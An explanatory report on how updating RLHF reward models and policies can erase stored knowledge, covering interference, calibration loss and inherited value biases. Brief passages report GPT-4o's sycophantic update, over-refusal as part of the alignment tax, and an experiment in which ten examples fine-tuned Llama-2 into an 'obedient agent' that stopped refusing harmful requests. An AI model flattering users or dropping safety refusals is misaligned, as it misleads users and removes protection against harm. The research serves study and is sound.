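# Updating a Reward Model Without Erasing What an AI System Knows

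## Reward models, policies and what an update can erase

A reward model is a network trained to give higher scores to answers or actions that people would like better. Developers use the scores to train a second network, the policy, which produces the answers or actions. Both networks are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main techniques for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

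In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, for instance to balance a pole on a cart, and the reward is a fixed part of its surroundings. In RLHF, the designer learns the reward from human preferences and so controls it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The designer can therefore revise it when tastes or rules change, or when an error is found. But a reward model usually shares weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with a large model that also holds knowledge of language and the world, or it is used to retrain such a model. An update meant to change only the values can therefore damage that knowledge.

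In this report, the value component is whichever part of a system determines what it scores as better or worse, and the knowledge store is whichever part holds what it has learned about language or the world. The value component is different from the "value function" of reinforcement learning, which predicts future reward. Whether a system has two separate parts or one set of weights that does both jobs depends partly on its design and is partly an open empirical question.

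### How a reward model produces a score

To build a reward model, developers start with a language model pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They replace its last layer, which made the word predictions, with a small layer that has a single output. The pretrained part is called the backbone, and the new layer is the reward head. Backbones range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and larger ones generally perform better on material that was not in their training data.

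To score an answer, the network reads the prompt and the answer as one text. The backbone turns the text into a list of numbers, its internal state, and the head reads that state at the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes the step as

$$r(x,y) = h_{[x,y]}\,W_r$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the list of numbers and W the head's weights. If h has 2,048 entries, the simplest head has 2,048 weights. It can only weigh up what h already contains, so whatever the reward model needs to understand about an answer has to come from the backbone.

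The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Suppose the prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer gives a figure in days and adds a reminder to reheat the rice thoroughly; the other gives the same figure and stops. The graders choose the answer with the reminder. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

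$$P = \sigma(r_{c} - r_{r}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{c}-r_{r})}}, \qquad L = -\log P$$

Here r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r is the score of the rejected one. If the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer with the reminder and 0.3 to the plain one, the difference is 1.2, P is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.693, and the loss approaches zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected one's.

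Each pair pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.23 for the rice example. Suppose the developer then decides that the reminders irritate people and reverses the label. The old scores give the plain answer a probability of only 0.23, so the loss rises to 1.46 and 1 − P rises to 0.77. The same pair now pushes more than three times as hard, in the opposite direction.

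The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave each probability unchanged. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects. A rise in the average score after an update is therefore not evidence that the model has improved.

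Developers can train the head and the backbone together, or they can freeze the backbone, leaving it unchanged while the head learns. *OR Else* (2026) describes a small reward model with a frozen backbone. The backbone is a compressed Llama model with about one billion parameters, and the head has one hidden layer and roughly one million parameters. Only the head learned from the 8,000 preference pairs.

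Some reward models have no such head. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique in words, and hybrids, which produce both a critique and a score. In a purely generative design, the value component is hard to locate because the model produces its judgement the same way it produces any other text.

### From the score to the policy

The policy normally begins as a language model that can already follow instructions. It writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process goes too far, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy can raise its score while its real quality falls (over-optimisation). Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost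 that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. Lambert gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

where π is the policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

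$$\pi_{*}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model splits its probability equally between the two rice answers, whose original scores are 1.5 and 0.3, the ideal policy with β at 1 gives the reminder 77% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives the plain answer about six times in a million. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its score, so in theory this stage only reweights what the reference model could already produce.

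In practice, training has to reach this optimum by changing the policy's weights, which also produce its answers to every other question. The penalty is usually computed only on the prompts in the training run, so it includes no term for other prompts, such as a chemistry question that wasn't in the run.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the last formula to express the reward in terms of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, and one set of weights serves as both the value component and the knowledge store.

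### Why developers change a reward model after release

Sometimes the reward signal turns out to be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

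The material a reward model judges can also change. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for computer-generated images to the output of newer image generators, with the goal of keeping the preferences the model had already learned. Sometimes only the rule changes, as when a new law requires an assistant to give a warning it never gave before.

These cases require different amounts of forgetting. A reward model that has to cover new image generators should keep everything it learned before. One that has to stop favouring the rice reminder must lose that preference, and anything else it loses in the process counts as damage.

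### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from

Researchers have worried since the end of the 1980s that new training wipes out old learning. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with raising the problem. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve the number one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding sums for the number two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget, but gradually.

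French traces this forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise and cope with damaged input. Training on a second task changes the weights that worked for the first, and the procedure doesn't check whether they still work for it. Any learning system faces a version of this problem, known as the trade-off between stability and plasticity, because it has to change enough to learn new material but stay stable enough to keep the old.

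Two findings in the review make catastrophic interference look less severe. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often relearned very quickly what it had apparently lost, so a failed test does not prove that the information is gone, though later work found cases of deeper loss. McRae and Hetherington found that networks first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain showed no catastrophic interference in later learning. Language is such a domain, and today's backbones are trained on a great deal of it. This may partly explain why updates today more often weaken old learning than erase it, though results from 1990s networks are weak evidence about language models.

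### Three losses that look alike

People use "forgetting" for at least three different kinds of damage, and an update may cause one without the others.

After training on new pairs, a reward model may rank old pairs less well than before. *HPSv3++* gives this risk as its reason for not fine-tuning directly on the new images alone. Measurements from DPO, where the policy is also the reward model, suggest that the loss can be moderate. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained first on pairs about harmlessness and then on pairs about helpfulness. The average margin by which it favoured the harmless answer fell by almost a quarter, from 0.925 to 0.707, but stayed above the neutral baseline. In other settings, the earlier preferences held steady or improved.

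**Knowledge needed for judging.** An update may leave a reward model's preferences intact but damage the knowledge it needs to apply them. In the rice example, the graders want a correct figure. If training makes the backbone's internal states for "four days" and "four weeks" nearly indistinguishable to the head, the model can no longer apply the preference for correct answers. The Bradley-Terry loss does little to prevent this, because it has no term for predicting text or recalling facts and preserves knowledge only as far as the training pairs require it. Freezing the backbone prevents this damage.

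An update can erase the policy's own knowledge and skill, making the assistant worse at something it used to do. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate streets from compass directions. Training them to imitate fixed examples cut their accuracy on left-and-right directions from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. He also cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting closely tracked how far the policy had drifted from its starting point, measured as KL divergence on the new task.

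*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) complicates the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning is fairly safe. It trained models that handle both images and text on a succession of tasks and found that reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting. The KL penalty failed to prevent the forgetting and slowed the learning of new tasks. Drift on the current task helped predict forgetting only when the old and new tasks were similar enough. The two sets of findings are compatible if the earlier experiments happened to use more similar tasks, but a developer can't assume that a given reward update will cause little forgetting.

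The type of update determines which kind of damage is possible:

| Update | Earlier preferences | Knowledge needed for judging | The policy's knowledge and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the reward head, backbone frozen | At risk | Safe | Safe until someone retrains the policy |
| Retrain the whole reward model | At risk | At risk | Safe until someone retrains the policy |
| Train the policy on a finished reward model | Safe in the reward model | Safe in the reward model | At risk |
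| Train the policy with DPO | At risk | Same weights as the policy's knowledge | At risk |

Damage to a reward model also affects the policy trained on it. A reward model that cannot distinguish four days from four weeks will score both answers alike, so training on those scores gives the policy no reward for keeping the right figure, even if the policy had it when training began. Judging by the policy's outputs alone, this is easy to mistake for ordinary forgetting. Rolling the policy back and training it again on the same reward model would bring the error back.

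For the policy there is an established measure, the alignment tax: the loss of general ability after training for preferences or safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference between two test results,

$$\Delta_{tax} = \Phi(\theta_{pre}; D_{eval}) - \Phi(\theta_{safe}; D_{eval})$$

where Φ is the score on a suite of general tests D, and the two θs are the model's weights before and after safety training. A model that scores 68 before and 64 after has paid a tax of four points. Gradient interference, in which the new training pushes on weights that support older abilities, explains part of the tax, but Sun and colleagues are careful to list other possible causes, among them poorly chosen data, a badly specified objective and a model that has learned to refuse too often. A model that declines a question it could have answered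 loses the same mark as one that no longer has the answer, and the two call for different repairs. The figure also depends on the suite: a gain in instruction-following can hide a loss in arithmetic, and an ability that no test covers can vanish at no apparent cost.

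## How a change of values damages knowledge

A model with only two weights is enough to show how training on a new answer can spoil an old one.

### Interference in shared weights

Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 1), it correctly answers 2 for the old input (1, 1). A developer now wants the new input (1, 0) to give 3 instead of 1. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the input number it multiplies. The second number in the new input is 0, so only the first weight changes, and training ends at (3, 1). The model now gives the right answer for the new input, but its answer for the old input has changed from 2 to 4.

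The old answer changed because both inputs use the first weight. Suppose the new input is (1, −1) instead, again with a target of 3. Gradient descent now raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, ending at (2.5, −0.5). The new input gives 3, and the old one still gives 2. For any model of this kind, the change in the old answer is

$$\Delta y_{old} = c\,(x_{new} \cdot x_{old})$$

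where c is how far the weights moved along the new input. The dot product of the two inputs is 1 in the harmful case and 0 in the harmless one.

In a large network, gradients take the place of the inputs. If g is the gradient of the loss on an old task and Δθ is a small update to the weights, then, as Sun and colleagues write it,

$$L_{old}(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx L_{old}(\theta) + \langle g, \Delta\theta \rangle$$

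An update at right angles to g therefore leaves the old loss almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing from each safety update the part along gradients from general tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially scored 67.28 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Ordinary DPO on safety data cut the score to 41.22, while DPO with the interfering part removed cut it only to 63.77. Some of the difference may come from a weaker update, because the modified DPO also improved safety less. It raised the score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 56.59 to 85.89, while ordinary DPO raised it to 97.66.

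The damage also depends on the direction of the update. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.33 to 1.57. Protecting a gradient taken from helpfulness data raised the score only to 1.94, while protecting one from truthfulness data raised it to 3.17. These scores are very low, so the differences come from few questions. The pattern still fits the two-weight model, in which an update harms only what it overlaps with.

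### Distorted features

A new reward head usually starts with random weights. One common explanation of the harm this causes is that the head's early mistakes send large gradients into the backbone. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, give a different argument, which holds even when every training step is infinitesimally small. They compare fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, with linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only the head. Their theory uses a simple linear model:

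$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x$$

Here B is the backbone, which turns the input x into features, and v is the head. Training changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Features for other inputs do not change, but the head, which is applied to both, adapts to the changed features.

For example, suppose the correct answer is twice the sum of two inputs. The backbone already computes the sum with weights (1, 1), so the ideal head is 2, but the head starts at 1. The only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 2. If the backbone is frozen, the head moves to 2, and the model also gives the correct answer, 2, for the unseen input (0, 1). If both parts train together in small steps, the head and the first backbone weight each rise to about 1.41, where their product is 2. The second backbone weight receives no gradient and stays at 1, so the model gives 1.41 instead of 2 for the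 unseen input, even though the training error is zero.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. On images like those in training, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Stopping the training early did not close the gap. Training the head first and then the whole network did help, giving 85.7% and 68.9%. The head is then already close to a good solution when the backbone starts training, so the backbone changes less. On one dataset, its features for familiar images shifted by an average of 0.0011, compared with 0.0188 under ordinary fine-tuning.

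The advantage of linear probing depends on whether the pretrained features are good enough for the new task, and they may not be for preferences. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) built reward models from a two-billion-parameter language model. They compared freezing the backbone, training the whole network as usual, and training with an added text-generation loss meant to keep the backbone's internal states useful for language. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs each reward model ranked correctly. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain prompts and answers unlike those in training.

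| Training method | Training pairs | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Whole network | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Whole network with text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Frozen backbone | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Whole network | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Whole network with text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

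The frozen backbone did worst in every column, the opposite of Kumar's result on unfamiliar images. Freezing preserves the backbone's knowledge, but this backbone's features did not contain enough of what the graders cared about. The text loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, as one would expect if ordinary training distorts features. Yang and colleagues separately claim that the text loss prevents overfitting, which may also have helped here, so these results only partly support the distortion explanation.

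When a developer updates an existing reward model, the risk depends on whether they keep the old head or replace it with a random one. Under Kumar's argument, keeping the head should cause less distortion, because a head that already works is a much better starting point. That prediction is weaker when the update reverses a preference, because the old head then starts out wrong on the pairs the update is meant to change.

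### Preferences that cover too little

The Bradley-Terry loss constrains scores only on the pairs in the training set. In the two-weight model, training on inputs of the form (1, 0) determines the first weight, but any value of the second fits the data equally well. The model's output for (0, 1) therefore depends on the second weight's initial value.

The same thing can happen with the rice reminder. Suppose a developer collects several thousand new cooking pairs in which graders reject the answer with the reminder. The rejected answer is also the longer one in nearly every pair, so "reminders are bad" and "long answers are bad" fit the data equally well. The two rules give different results on a question about medicine doses, where the longer answer may be the one with the necessary warning, but the new pairs include no such question. A policy trained on the resulting score can then drift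 towards short answers on every topic, which is one route to over-optimisation.

Yang's results give some evidence that smaller training sets make this worse. When the number of pairs fell from 400,000 to 40,000, ordinary training of the whole network scored 3.1 points lower on HHH-Alignment and 2.1 lower on MT-Bench. Adding the text loss reduced these drops to 1.1 and 0.4 points. However, both training sets came from the same broad collection, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of narrower data. A set of 40,000 pairs about a single subject could do more harm.

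### Narrower and overconfident output

Preference training can also make a policy worse at predicting text in general, partly because of the objective itself. When the KL penalty is weak, as the rice example showed, the ideal policy puts almost all its probability on the best-scoring answers. A model trained this way no longer estimates how often people write each answer.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured the effect by comparing base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with preference-tuned versions of the same models. They tested the models on nine collections of text, including text similar to the pretraining data (such as Wikipedia and web pages), news stories and scientific papers published after the models were built, and instructions or conversations with assistants. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to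 the words that actually come next. The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, even on the conversations, which their tuning had prepared them for.

Tuning also made the models worse at ranking possible words, so the higher perplexity did not just reflect overconfidence in their first choice. Li and colleagues tested this on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a story passage, by counting how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. After tuning, the average rose from 7.62 to 9.99 for the Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion version.

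The tuned models were also more repetitive. On their own output, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that the most common run of ten tokens appeared in about 60% of a tuned model's answers. They suggest that the repeated passages act as an outline that keeps a long answer coherent, and that a model built to act may always have to give up some ability to predict. The experiments do not settle this. The comparison also covers every training stage between the base model and the finished assistant, including training on example answers, so it cannot show how much of the lost predictive ability comes from training on preferences alone.

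The loss of calibration is easier to trace to the preference stage. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had become less well calibrated during post-training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that work for the broader point that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages by comparing three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on example answers were better calibrated.

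Its explanation is based on the training losses. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a model trained to predict text gets its lowest average loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. DPO's loss depends only on which of two answers the graders prefer, so it does not penalise raising that probability to 0.99. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews a related explanation called preference collapse, in which optimising for the preferred answer leads a model to ignore other answers that may also be correct.

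The loss can be large. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual queries and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. After post-training, the gap rose from 1.7 to 26.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8 to 26.2 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024, and developers have changed their methods since, so these figures are a poor guide to the loss in the newest models.

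*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) proposes counting the loss of calibration as part of the alignment tax, which usually covers only accuracy. An assistant can answer test questions as accurately as before and still lose its ability to tell which answers are doubtful. Another model may be able to correct for this loss. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a separate pretrained model, Gemma-3-12B, to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced its calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. Because the correction came from another model, this result is not evidence that GPT-4o itself still held the information.

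### Erased or only harder to reach

A model that fails an old test may have lost the information, or may still store it but no longer produce it when asked. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call the second case spurious forgetting. To separate it from real loss, they invented 200,000 people with birthdays, employers and other attributes. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

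Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% if they did this early in the new training, and to 96% if they did it at the end. The retraining data didn't contain those answers, so the model must still have stored them. This repair needs a lot of the old data, though, which a developer may no longer have. They had some success without the old data by freezing the lower layers during the new training, which raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

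A second experiment, by Zheng and colleagues, used much less data. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test, and trained it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its refusal rate fell to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. But the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have scored just as well. The result does not prove that the model's original judgement about what to refuse had survived.

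An update meant to remove a preference may leave it in the reward model's weights. Even if the new model stops favouring the rice reminder, a small amount of later training could bring the old preference back.

Lost abilities can sometimes be recovered without further training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) did this by changing the prompt. They argue that a model has to infer its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. A prompt that avoids the bias can bring out the old ability. Their result concerns abilities that survive fine-tuning in this way, and they do not estimate what share of forgetting is of this kind.

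Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how hidden and real losses can occur in the same training run. They trained a small network on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose towns, employers and other answers came from separate lists, and then trained it only on new people. Whether recall of the old facts collapsed depended only on the range of the new data. When the new answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly. When they came only from B's list, recall of group A collapsed early, partly recovered as training continued, and then declined slowly.

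The cause is a version of the overlap in the two-weight model. Questions about different people have similar internal representations, so errors on new people also push the network's internal states for old people. To a first approximation, the state for an old fact a changes as

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where α measures how much the representations have in common and the last term is the average error gradient on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. All the old states therefore move together, towards the new answers, and keep their positions relative to one another. The old facts are still there, but the network's output layer now favours answers from B's list.

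The recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, the part of the state that identifies a particular fact shrinks. At first this helps the new training, because that part still leads to wrong answers for the new people. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses the shift.

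Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by splitting the change in each old fact's output scores into a part common to all the facts and a part specific to each. Subtracting the common part eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. That decline comes from the changes specific to each fact, which build up during training and can't be undone by any single correction.

Palit and colleagues found a similar division in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about one billion parameters. After they trained it on new facts, its recall of earlier facts collapsed. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, but also lowered recall of the new facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Recovery during ordinary training was less reliable. It occurred when the new facts were arbitrary, such as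 invented people with random employers, but not when they concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. This evidence comes from one small pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues expect the recovery driven by normalisation to be weaker on real data.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that some losses are not easy to reverse. When they trained base and preference-tuned models further on each collection of text, the tuned models still predicted that text less well than the base models did. Although a successful recovery is evidence that knowledge survived, this failure does not prove that the ability was gone, since longer training or another method might have restored it.

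None of these experiments updated a reward model, where the two kinds of forgetting should have different effects. If an update shifts the internal states for two answers by the same amount, a simple reward head changes both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Normalisation may shrink that difference, but the better answer should still score higher. Changes specific to each answer do not cancel. If they have made the internal states for "four days" and "four weeks" hard to tell apart, correcting a shift common to all answers will not separate them again.

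## Whether values and knowledge are stored apart in a trained network

A developer who wants to change only a system's values needs to know whether the network stores them separately from its knowledge. Values might have their own weights, or their own direction in the network's internal state. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that grows stronger when a property such as harmfulness is present. Researchers have looked for both and found partial separation.

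### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and gives it many of the values its developers want it to have. If values and knowledge were stored separately, post-training could change the values without changing the stored facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

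Du and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts. They gave a model a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, and recorded its internal state at every layer and token. They then gave it a false statement that differed only in the city, and replaced one internal state with its counterpart from the true statement. If the model's output moved from false towards true, the replaced state carried the relevant fact. They repeated the swap at every layer and token to map where the facts are stored. Over seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and fully post-trained Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher. However, the maps would not show small differences, because the researchers sorted the values in each map into 20 levels and set the lower half to zero.

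The researchers also moved internal states between the base model and the post-trained model. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

The direction for truthfulness also survived. Du and colleagues computed it by subtracting the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones. In the post-trained Llama, a classifier built from the base model's direction sorted true from false statements with accuracy within four percentage points of one built from the post-trained model's own direction.

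The results for refusal were different. Removing the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model cut them only to 95%. So post-training had changed how the model refuses while leaving its facts where they were, much as we would expect if values were stored separately from knowledge.

This is the best evidence for separation, but it is limited. A map of where facts are stored doesn't measure how many the model can still recall, and the statements were simple and unambiguous. Du and colleagues counted any answer that opened with a phrase such as "I can't" as a refusal, so the direction may control the act of refusing rather than the judgement that a request is harmful. They also could not locate the change in confidence that post-training causes. They examined entropy neurons, which make a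 model's output probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order, and found largely the same neurons in both models.

### Where a reward score forms

Du and colleagues studied models that write answers. For reward models, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides a set of tracing tools that start from the reward head. In the usual design, each layer of the backbone adds two contributions to the internal state: one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The final state is the sum of these contributions, so the score is a sum too:

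$$r = w \cdot h_{0} + \sum_{l}\left(w \cdot a_l + w \cdot m_l\right) + b$$

Here w is the head's weights, h₀ is the initial representation of the text, a and m are the attention and MLP contributions of layer l, and b is a constant.

Nadaf applied this to a Skywork reward model with eight billion parameters and 32 layers. The score gap between the better and the worse answer reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. For nearly every pair of answers, the last few MLPs were among the ten largest contributors to the gap. A developer might conclude that the values are stored in the last three layers and retrain only those.

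A causal test pointed to different components. Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer but replaced one component's output with its output for the rejected answer. On a pair about helpfulness, replacing the first layer's MLP output changed the score by 30.31 points, while replacing the late MLPs that contributed most to the score had almost no effect. On a pair about correctness, attention in the middle layers had the largest effect. Across all components, the size of a component's contribution and the effect of replacing its output had an average rank correlation of −0.256 over three pairs. Three pairs are too few for the exact figure to mean much, but the result doesn't support editing the largest contributors.

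The two results are compatible. The first layers turn words into the features that later layers use, so replacing their output is close to giving the model a different answer. Nadaf suggests that late layers matter less in the causal test because parallel paths can compensate for them. The calculation may also overstate how late the preference forms, because the head's weights fit the final state and would miss a preference that earlier layers encode in another form. In ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 scores, the gap reached half its size earlier, at 64% to 78% of the depth on average, with wide variation between pairs.

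Nadaf also looked for directions that represent single concepts. In the Skywork model, adding the direction for agreement to the internal state raised the score linearly. Adding the directions for confidence and for hedging also raised the score, with slopes of 0.766 and 0.711, although the two concepts are near opposites. The extracted directions most likely share some component that has little to do with the concepts they are named for. If so, removing "agreement" from the head could weaken several other preferences, even though its linear effect would otherwise make it a convenient target for an edit.

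### Values that come with the backbone

Developers usually choose a reward model's backbone for its ability and expect the preference pairs to supply the values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models also inherit values from the backbone. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the scores for many one-word answers. They then used word lists compiled by psychologists to compare the scores of agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), with those of communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

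Ten leading reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma, answered 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Different preference data can't fully explain them, because in earlier work that Christian and colleagues cite, one developer trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, and the Gemma model still gave its top scores to variants of "Love" while the Llama model gave them to "Freedom".

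They traced the difference back to the language models themselves. The formula for the ideal policy, rearranged, gives the reward that would turn one language model into another:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)}$$

where c depends only on the prompt. On its own, this ratio gives huge values to words that neither model would ever use, so Christian and colleagues weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

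$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability p of 0.1 and Llama gives it a probability q of 0.4. The log ratio is 1.39 and the weighted score is 0.35. A junk word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is about 0.000003. When Christian and colleagues scored the roughly 85,500 tokens that a small Llama and a small Gemma model share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried.

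The pretrained versions showed the same split between agency and communion words. In a pretrained model, a high probability for "love" is partly a prediction of what people write when asked about the greatest thing in the world. It is hard to say whether this tendency is part of the model's values or its knowledge of text, but a reward model built from the pretrained model inherits the tendency in either case.

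More preference data reduces the bias slowly. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a Llama and a Gemma backbone with identical settings and the same 77,000 pairs. The gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. In runs on another dataset, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third backbone, Qwen, was more biased towards communion than Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with the others. An update of a few thousand pairs would probably leave most of such a bias in place, unless the pairs addressed it directly.

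The gap was also striking in the finished reward models from Yang and colleagues, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues suggest that the text loss used to train those models may also preserve the backbone's biases, though they did not test its effect separately. If they are right, using this loss to protect a reward model's knowledge also protects values that nobody chose.

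The fact that reward models inherit biases from their backbones rules out the simplest account, in which the backbone supplies only knowledge and the preference pairs supply all the values. It does not prove that values and knowledge are inseparable, since a backbone could store its biases separately from its knowledge. The measurements cover only single-word answers to unusual questions, although earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

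### Narrow training with wider effects

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about adjusting values outside the main model, reports that the measured values of three language models shifted after training on material about mathematics, medicine or law. If knowledge and values were fully separate, teaching a model mathematics should not change its views on family or authority.

The test has 60 questions covering four scales, such as individualism against collectivism. A model answers each question 20 times, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer is, for example, more individualistic than a fixed reference answer. The share of answers judged more individualistic is the model's position on that scale. Training on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 52.2% to 57.7%, with a value drift of 0.077, where zero means no change. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B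 improved from 36.5% to 38.1% and had a larger drift of 0.119.

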